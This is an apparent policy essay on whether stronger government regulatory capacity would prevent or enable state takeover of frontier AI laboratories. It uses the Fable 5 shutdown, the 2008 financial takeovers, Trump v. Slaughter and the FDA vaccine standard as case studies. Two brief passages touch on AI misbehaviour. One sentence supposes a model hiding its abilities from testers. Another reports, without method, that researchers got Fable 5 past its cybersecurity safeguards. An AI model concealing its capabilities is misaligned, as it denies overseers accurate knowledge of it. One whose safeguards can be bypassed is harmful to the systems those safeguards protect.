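Better tests and more expert staff would help a government supervise private laboratories. Winter and Bullock hope that this preparation would also make the government less likely to take over the laboratories. They write of an AI emergency, "The better informed the government is, the less heavy-handed its response." They expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly and clumsily once it realizes how much is about to change. Their reasoning seems to be that an informed government would notice danger earlier and have milder measures ready, so it would have less reason to seize control in a crisis.

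### From a warning to a milder response

Suppose a government testing office finds in March that a new model can break into the systems that control power stations. The office tells the developer and the energy department. The developer delays the release, the power companies repair their software, and by June the danger has mostly passed. Without the office, officials first learn of the danger from a blackout in June. They don't know which model caused it or whether other models could do the same, so they may decide to take control of every laboratory that could have built the model.

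The good outcome in March is possible only if testers find the danger well before it does harm. They might get no such warning if a model hid its abilities or gained them suddenly. Decision-makers also have to listen to the testers, which they apparently did not do when they restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. Finally, the milder measure has to work, and delaying a release would not work if someone had already stolen the weights.

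The argument also depends on officials seeing a takeover as a last resort. If they fear what a laboratory might do, a less drastic way to remove the danger should satisfy them. Bullock similarly suggests that if rapid progress in AI led voters to demand regulation, companies might prefer a government that could respond in a competent, targeted way.

### When the government wants an advantage

Governments can have economic reasons for a takeover as well as fear, and better safety tests would not weaken the economic motive. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, lists job protection and wealth-sharing, along with safety and security, among the usual arguments for state control or ownership of powerful technology. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, President Trump told TIME that he "might" take government stakes in the two companies,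 and described the government's purchase of Intel shares as a deal made "for the country".

A regulator's evaluations could strengthen the military case for a government takeover. If an evaluation shows that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into protected networks, a safety official will see a reason to delay its release, but a general may see a weapon that the armed forces should have first. Delaying the release would not give the armed forces exclusive use of the model. A regulator also cannot pool the country's chips and researchers, as Aschenbrenner wants the government to do.

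Some kinds of capacity might still make a takeover less likely. If laboratories could keep out foreign spies, Aschenbrenner's case for a government project would lose much of its force. Skilled contracting staff could also get the armed forces what they need from a private supplier on terms both sides accept. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly a failure to agree on such terms. Neither measure would satisfy a president who wanted to deny the best systems to everyone else.

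### The improvised shutdown of Fable 5

The Fable 5 episode is the closest thing yet to an AI emergency in which the US government had to improvise. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary testing framework. Ten days after the order, the framework did not yet exist, and Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. The Commerce Department responded with an export-control order. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for everyone.

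This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The tool was a poor fit because, as the Atlantic Council explains, such controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. The Council blames the episode on the lack of any clear, public process for restricting a private AI model. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) similarly suggests that these sudden policy changes are evidence that a more stable regulatory system is needed. If the law had let Commerce suspend only the affected functions for three days while testers checked the report, hundreds of millions of people might have kept access to the model.

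The episode gives less support to the idea that information alone prevents overreaction. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic said that, before release, it had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the British AI institute and others. The Commerce Department also had a testing agreement with the company. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. If that is true, the government mainly lacked a narrower, enforceable order.

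Anthropic disagreed that there was an emergency, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A good testing office could probably have checked this quickly by giving several models the same task. Such a check may be the most useful thing the office can do in a crisis, because showing that a danger is ordinary removes the case for drastic action.

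Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after nineteen days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. There was no government takeover, but the private negotiation gave the government a lasting say in Anthropic's releases, a small step towards soft nationalization.

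### Powers that invite use

Critics of Winter and Bullock's approach could reply that a better-equipped government would intervene more often. Officials with a new power may start to see problems that seem to call for it. Bullock admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse new powers. He and Winter mainly answer that most of their recommendations, such as reporting duties and evaluations, are not coercive.

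This answer leaves out the authority to update rules and definitions, which Winter and Bullock want agencies to have. That authority is closer to coercive power. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend legal duties to companies the legislature never had in mind. It may also get to decide whether a model has met the condition that triggers a stricter rule.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations but doubts that the measures are as harmless as they suggest. In his newsletter, Import AI, he notes that a sufficiently motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. The use of export controls to take a chatbot offline is an example, but it is only partial evidence against Winter and Bullock, since export controls were coercive from the start.

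The administration's review of new models is a better test, because it began as a voluntary arrangement. Mondaq's *License To Model*, an analysis by lawyers, describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the unpublished framework a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the executive order on AI relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking. CAISI has no power to block a release, but a company that knows what happened to Fable 5 has good reason to treat CAISI's requests as orders.

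Later governments may also use a power for purposes that its creators would have rejected. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* traces the Fable 5 order to an older belief, shared by Anthropic, that the executive should use national security tools to keep America ahead in technology. The Biden administration had proposed using export controls and executive agreements to decide who around the world could have access to AI. The next administration had different aims but could use the same wide discretion.

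Winter and Bullock's answer is also in tension with their original claim. Information and evaluations are hard to abuse because they do not compel anyone, but for the same reason they cannot replace a takeover. If a developer refuses to delay a dangerous model, officials need an order they can lawfully give. If every available order is sweeping, better information may only lead them to give one sooner. Some new coercive power therefore seems necessary. Winter and Bullock's conditional rules come closest to providing it, but their argument works only if the law creates those rules before the emergency and keeps them narrow.

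### Officials who understand AGI may want it more

Officials who understand what AGI could do may become more interested in controlling it. Governments have usually tried to control technologies they thought would change the balance of military power, and national security staff tend to notice such technologies before most politicians do. Training these staff to evaluate frontier models would help them notice sooner. Monitoring could also make a later takeover easier. An official who had spent two years inside a laboratory would know its leading researchers, computing clusters and security arrangements, and would be an obvious choice to run it. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about new powers because it applies even to voluntary measures.

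The history of encryption offers some support for the view that expertise can lead an agency to seek more control. In the early 1990s the National Security Agency knew more about codes than any other part of the US government, and it wanted more control over civilian encryption. It designed the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 and which would have let the government decrypt private telephone calls with legal authorization. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, a researcher at AT&T published a flaw in the design in 1994, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

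However, the agency may have wanted control because part of its job was to intercept messages. A civilian testing office has less reason to want its own laboratory. Officials who understand frontier development might also find a takeover less attractive, because they expect many researchers to leave a government project or see the value of having several laboratories check each other's work. The effect of building expertise early probably depends largely on whether a government places its experts in a civilian office or an intelligence agency.

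### Four takeovers in September 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is a useful comparison because the US government took control of four very large companies within three weeks, with very different degrees of legal preparation. Winter and Bullock do not discuss the crisis, so this comparison is an addition to their argument.

| Company | Procedure in place | What the government took | What followed |
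|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 6 September | Conservatorship, strengthened by Congress on 30 July | Control of both companies, and rights to buy 79.9% of their common shares | Both were still in conservatorship more than fifteen years later |
| AIG, 16 September | None for the group as a whole | A 79.9% stake, in return for a loan of up to $85 billion | The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012 |
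| Washington Mutual, 25 September | Receivership for failed banks | The whole bank, for less than a day | JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion |

Washington Mutual, with about $307 billion in assets, was the largest bank to fail in American history. Its regulator closed it and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC followed a procedure it had used many times and sold the bank the same day, and its branches opened the next morning. Depositors lost nothing, while shareholders and many bondholders lost heavily.

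AIG was an insurance group that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments and could no longer meet their demands for cash. State regulators supervised its insurance companies and a federal office supervised the parent company, but nobody had a procedure for winding down the whole group. The Federal Reserve therefore used an emergency power from the 1930s to lend AIG money and demanded most of the company's shares in return. Congress did not vote on the rescue. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, though he awarded no damages. Two years later an appeals court threw out that ruling because the shareholder had no right to bring the claim.

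The contrast between these two companies partly fits Winter and Bullock's argument. The government had prepared for bank failures, so it took over Washington Mutual under known rules and gave up control almost at once. It had not prepared for a failure like AIG's, and it became the insurer's majority owner on doubtful legal authority. But preparation shortened the takeover of Washington Mutual rather than preventing it. A lack of preparation doesn't always lead to state ownership either. The day before the AIG rescue, the government had let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, though that investment bank also fell outside the FDIC's procedure.

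Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed home loans, fit the objection better. Their regulator could already place them in conservatorship, which meant running them in place of their boards. In July 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked Congress for much greater power to support the two companies. He argued that if the markets knew he had this power, he might never need to use it. The resulting law created a stronger regulator, widened the grounds for conservatorship, let the Treasury invest in the companies and barred courts from restraining most of a conservator's actions. The government used these powers less than six weeks later.

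The 2008 law probably did not cause the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both companies were losing money on mortgages, and Congress had acted because officials already feared that they would collapse. Without the law, the government might have improvised something as sweeping as the AIG rescue. Still, the episode shows that a strong power held in reserve may not prevent a crisis. It also shows why a takeover law should specify how government control ends. The FDIC had to dispose of Washington Mutual, but the 2008 law set no date for returning Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to their owners.

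In 2010 Congress created a procedure for winding down large financial companies other than banks. The same law stopped the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending power to rescue a single company. Winter and Bullock's programme for AI resembles the first reform, but they do not propose to narrow existing emergency powers.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Officials took over the companies of 2008 because they were collapsing, so the crisis offers no evidence about what a government would do if it wanted a successful AI laboratory for military advantage. The FDIC could also solve its problem by selling the bank, but selling a dangerous model to a rival laboratory would not remove the danger. Finally, a government would find it much harder to give up the most capable AI system in the world than an insurance company, which gave the government little that it wanted to keep.

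### Which kinds of capacity would help

Regulatory capacity is most likely to prevent a takeover when it removes a reason for one. Laboratory security reduces the fear of theft, and workable contracts let the military meet its ordinary needs without a takeover. Independent tests that compare several models can show that an alarm is false. If the alarm is real, the same tests could make a takeover more likely, but officials would at least be responding to a real danger. Channels for warning power companies and hospitals let the government do something useful without involving the laboratory.

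Narrow legal powers could help too, if Congress wrote them in advance. The law might require any order suspending one function of a model to include written reasons, be open to quick appeal in court, and expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. If the law also allowed temporary control of a failing laboratory, it could set a date for returning or selling the company, which the July 2008 law did not do. Such a law might make small interventions more common, but it would give a president less excuse for a large one, especially if it also ruled out using broader powers for the same purpose.

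Open-ended emergency authority, secret review schemes backed by threats, and definitions that an agency can expand without limit would probably all make a takeover more likely. The effect of expert staff depends on where they work. They would probably reduce the chance of a panicked seizure if they worked in a civilian office that compares models and reports dangers. But if they worked in an intelligence agency that wanted the strongest model for itself, they could supply much of the knowledge needed to take over a laboratory.

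## Whether earlier capacity would keep a project accountable

If the government took over AI development anyway, the experts and tests it had prepared earlier would still be useful. Winter and Bullock claim that the project Aschenbrenner predicts would "produce better outcomes" if the government began with good information, qualified staff and flexible ways of governing it. They are probably right, because officials who had tested frontier models for years would know which safety results to distrust and could start with security procedures their staff had already practised. Both would make an accident or a theft less likely.

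But a well-run project can still escape democratic control, because competence helps whoever gives the orders. Suppose a president orders a project to search the private messages of opposition politicians. If the staff are inexperienced, the search may take weeks, and a clumsy request for data may alert somebody in Congress. An expert team could finish in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing. The Atomic Energy Commission was highly competent, yet most members of Congress could not examine its scientific advisers' objections to the hydrogen bomb.

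Preparation could help democratic control indirectly, by giving overseers records to examine. A project that had inherited incident logs, test records and reporting forms could use them to answer a committee's questions, while an improvised project might not have kept such records, even if its director wanted to cooperate. Someone outside the project would still need the power to demand the records.

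In reply to two objections about democracy, Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and legitimacy often conflict. For example, an agency that skips the usual public comment period can act sooner, but citizens lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock want to balance the two, and argue that preparation gives society more options and more time to choose among them democratically. This is a good reason to prepare before anyone decides on a project, but it applies much less once the government has made its choice.

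They also take seriously the danger that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal and suggest a law barring officials from using any AI system that fails tests of whether it refuses illegal orders. Otherwise, they rely on oversight by elected bodies. How well this works for a state-led project depends on who appoints, funds and can dismiss the overseers.

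| Overseer | Who appoints | Who funds | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of CAISI | The executive branch | Congress | The executive branch |
| Inspector general of the Pentagon | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president, after notifying Congress |
| Expert board with binding powers, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Probably the president, at will |
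| Head of the Government Accountability Office | The president, with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend candidates | Congress | Congress, by impeachment or a joint resolution |
| Federal judge | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Congress, by impeachment |

Congress funds all five, so they differ mainly in who can dismiss them. This matters because an overseer who expects to be dismissed for an unwelcome finding may not record it.

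### Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to protect overseers from the president was to put them on a commission with fixed terms and let the president remove them only for a good reason. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) and largely ended it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he did not accuse them of any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained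 of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the officers who use that power must answer to him and he must answer to the people. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies for the United States. If the president controls such an agency, Roberts argued, voters know whom to blame when it does badly. *A President Unbound*, a critical essay, calls this the "unitary executive theory", which Roberts and other young lawyers in the Reagan administration developed.

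Roberts's democratic argument applies to AI. If five unelected experts could overrule the president on a national project, voters who disliked the result would have no way to remove them. But voters can't blame the president for a project kept secret from them, the next election may come long after the decisive training run, and a president in his second term won't face another election. Roberts also warned that independence from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. When the executive is running the project, Congress's influence over the overseers is an advantage.

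The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the central bank's distinct history. A new AI board could not easily claim that exception, because it would have no counterpart in the early republic.

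Roberts left more room for offices that have no executive power. He cited an earlier case suggesting that some investigative and informative work may simply assist Congress in making laws. That would be a safer legal basis for protecting a body that inspected an AI project and reported what it found. Protection for the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be much easier to challenge, because the project would need the board's approval before each major step. The Court has not ruled on a board that checks the government's own work, but a president would have a strong argument that anyone who can halt a defence project is using presidential power. Congress may therefore be unable to give overseers both the power to stop the project and protection from being fired by the president.

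The ruling also shows a risk of building regulatory capacity early. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, both suggested that Congress might never have given the commissions such broad powers without protection from the president. The president now controls those powers, and Gorsuch noted that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take them back. An AI agency created with wide authority and a bipartisan board could end up in the same position.

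### Rules that survive a dismissal

Congress can still decide what happens when the president fires an official. The Congressional Research Service lists several remaining tools, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members to make any decision, and a requirement that decisions pass by more than a simple majority.

Suppose a law bars any major training run until four of a board's five members approve it. Two members oppose a run, and the president fires them. The remaining three are too few to approve it, so the run can't lawfully start until the Senate confirms a replacement. If the law had instead let the project go ahead unless the board objected, firing those two members would have allowed the run to start.

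Under this arrangement, the board could be short of members when it needed to decide quickly, perhaps on whether to train a system to defend against an attack. A Senate controlled by the president's party might also confirm compliant replacements within days. But the Senate would have to vote on them, so the president could not remove the obstacle alone.

Staff below the board also need protection, because they are more likely to see an abuse first. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) examines whether the ruling affects them. Roberts referred to the president's "subordinates", which could include border guards as well as commissioners, and omitted the assurance about ordinary civil servants that the Court had given in earlier cases. Bednar thinks the best reading limits the ruling to senior officers, but he expects the administration to argue for a broader one. The ABA Journal reports that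 Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger called the wording "extraordinarily broad".

Federal employees were already afraid to report wrongdoing. Bednar notes that in a recent survey, only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation, compared with 72% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. He attributes the fall to the administration's wider treatment of the civil service, not to the ruling. An emergency procedure that lets any engineer raise the alarm will do little good if most engineers expect to be punished for using it.

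### Experts who work for Congress and the courts

*Slaughter* does not stop Congress from hiring its own experts. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the early 1970s until 1995. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised the office and chose its director, so the president could not appoint or dismiss the director.

In 1988, the office published a study of President Reagan's proposed system to shoot down Soviet missiles. The system's software would have had to work the first time, since nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it. The office, which had access to classified material, concluded that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Congress would need a similar kind of judgement about a secret AI system. But the office still depended on the executive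 to make its findings public. The Pentagon's security review delayed the unclassified version for months, and that version omitted some chapters.

Congress itself closed the office. Republicans won both chambers in 1994, promised to cut the legislature's spending, and ended the office's funding the next year. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work elsewhere, and some thought it favoured Democrats. It had cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's regular budget today, even before adjusting for inflation. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The president would not control a revived office, but it would still depend on the next majority in Congress.

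Overseers would also need access to secrets. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch controls access to its most sensitive programmes. In 1944 officials told a senator not to inform his own staff about the atomic bomb. Congress could pass a law requiring the executive to admit a few technical advisers from each party whenever it briefs the members they serve. Such a law would be easier to pass before a project began, while the executive had less to hide and there was still time to clear the advisers.

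The advisers would also need AI tools, since a handful of people could not review everything the project's systems did. Under the programme OpenAI announced for oversight bodies, the results would be available only to authorized government officials. This restriction is reasonable for secret records, but it means the tools would help Congress only if Congress itself had them.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and often have better access than Congress, but less job security. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled in September that Trump had broken the law, but declined to reinstate them because he could have given the notice and fired them again. The secretary of defence can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters, though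 Congress must be told. Inspectors general are most useful to democratic control when a congressional committee is ready to act on a report, or on news that someone has blocked one.

Judges have the strongest protection against dismissal, and they can appoint neutral experts when the evidence is technical. The court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance can call on outside advisers who know about privacy or communications technology. But most courts must wait for someone to sue. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. If a secret AI system marked a journalist as a security risk, the journalist would have the same difficulty. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the surveillance court's approval for each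 new category of domestic use, so that review would not depend on a victim discovering the use first.

### The vaccine standard of October 2020

Operation Warp Speed is a test of how an established regulator behaves when a president is in a hurry. The US government set up this partnership with drug companies in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. It committed more than 18 billion dollars to developing vaccines and buying doses in advance, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans may use a vaccine, also advised on the trials. Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine centre, had helped conceive the programme but soon withdrew to keep his role as a regulator separate from it.

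In September the FDA was preparing to ask vaccine companies for safety data that followed at least half of a trial's participants for at least two months after their final dose. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (2020) notes that this would make authorization before the presidential election on 3 November unlikely. The White House held the guidance back for review. On 5 October the New York Times reported that White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, were blocking it (KFF Health News, *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*).

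The FDA published the standard another way, by including the criteria in briefing papers it posted online on 6 October for a 22 October meeting of outside vaccine experts. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* reports that the White House approved the guidance shortly afterwards. But two administration officials said the guidance had simply completed its review, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Their account is harder to believe because Trump complained that night that the new rules were "just another political hit job", according to Roll Call. The FDA authorized the first two vaccines on 11 and 18 December, after the election.

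The law gave the FDA little protection. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, served at the president's pleasure, and the guidance was not binding, as Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) points out. Publicity helped more, because once doctors, companies and voters had seen the two-month figure, the White House could not lower it without explaining why. The advisory committee gave the agency a routine reason to publish and an expert audience that would notice a change. Lurie, in *FDA releases COVID-19 vaccine guidelines despite White House opposition*, adds that the FDA had already been giving individual companies this advice, so they knew what it expected.

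Expertise alone is a poor explanation for the FDA's strictness on vaccines, because the agency had been less strict earlier in the year. The Washington Post describes the vaccine criteria as far more rigorous than those the FDA had used for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and for blood plasma from recovered patients. The agency had much the same scientists and legal powers in each case. The comparison is imperfect, since a vaccine goes to hundreds of millions of healthy people and calls for more caution than a treatment for the sick. The FDA may also deserve only part of the credit. *Invited commentary*, an article on the American response to the pandemic, says that Warp Speed's own managers set stringent criteria for the large trials.

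An agency's resistance to an elected president can count as democratic. Trump kept the power to dismiss Hahn or argue openly for a shorter wait, and there was a real case for one while people were dying every day. But he could not lower the standard quietly. Voters learned about the dispute four weeks before the presidential election, which met the conditions of knowledge, reasons and timing better than a secret decision would have.

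### What a secret AI project would lack

A vaccine programme depends on public trust because people have to agree to the injection, which gave the White House a practical reason to accept a standard that doctors believed in. A secret system for surveillance or cyber operations does not need people to volunteer, so a president would lose much less by weakening its tests.

The FDA's approach would also be unavailable in a classified project, because an official who posted the project's briefing papers online could go to prison and journalists would have no public committee meeting to attend. The vaccine companies were independent as well. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed, according to *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process*, and would have suffered if the public had distrusted its product. A contractor whose only customer is the government has less reason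 to defend a strict standard.

Even in public health, experts do not think the events of 2020 proved that the system is safe. *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic* recommends an independent review of the threats to regulators during COVID-19 and further steps to reduce outside pressure on them in emergencies.

Congress could still borrow one part of the FDA's approach by publishing the rules for a secret project before the project exists. The rules might list the tests that any frontier system must pass, state which domestic uses are forbidden, and require the project to report any exception to a congressional committee. The test questions and results could stay secret, as Scale's chemistry questions do. If officials later dropped a test, the committee could compare their actions with a fixed standard. Writing such rules would take expertise, so regulatory capacity could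 directly support democratic control in this way. However, AI testing cannot yet produce many standards as simple as the FDA's two months of follow-up.

### Putting the two effects together

Capacity could change both the chance that a project happens (*p*) and the chance that it escapes democratic control if it does (*q*). The overall risk of an uncontrolled project is *p* × *q*. With the invented values *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, the risk is 0.15.

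Suppose that building capacity makes a takeover more tempting and raises *p* to 0.4. The overall risk then falls only if *q* drops below 0.375 (0.15 ÷ 0.4). So if a project becomes a third more likely, the chance of losing control of it has to fall by more than a quarter. If capacity instead makes a project less likely and lowers *p* to 0.25, the risk falls as long as *q* stays below 0.6.

An improvement in *q* can be misleading, because capacity may change which projects happen without making any of them more accountable. Suppose the original 0.3 consists of a 0.2 chance of a panicked project and a 0.1 chance of a carefully planned one. The panicked project has a 0.6 chance of escaping control and the planned one has a 0.3 chance, so the total risk is again 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. Better information might then halve the chance of a panicked project to 0.1 but triple the chance of a planned one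 to 0.3, because more officials understand what AI could do for them. The total chance of a project would rise to 0.4 and the average chance of escape would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, but the total risk would still be 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15.

The sum also leaves out the risk when there is no state-led project. Private companies then keep control, and they too could gain power that nobody can check. Suppose the chance of that is 0.2 without a government project and zero with one. The original risk is then 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.29. If *p* rises to 0.4, *q* only has to fall below 0.425 to reduce the total risk, because the project has replaced some of the private danger. Anyone who thinks private control is the greater threat will therefore accept a higher chance of a government project.

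Finally, the calculation treats every loss of control as equally bad. A project with excellent staff and secure computers might be less likely to escape democratic control but do far more damage if it did. If preparation doubled the harm from an uncontrolled project and left *p* unchanged, the expected harm would fall only if *q* fell by more than half.
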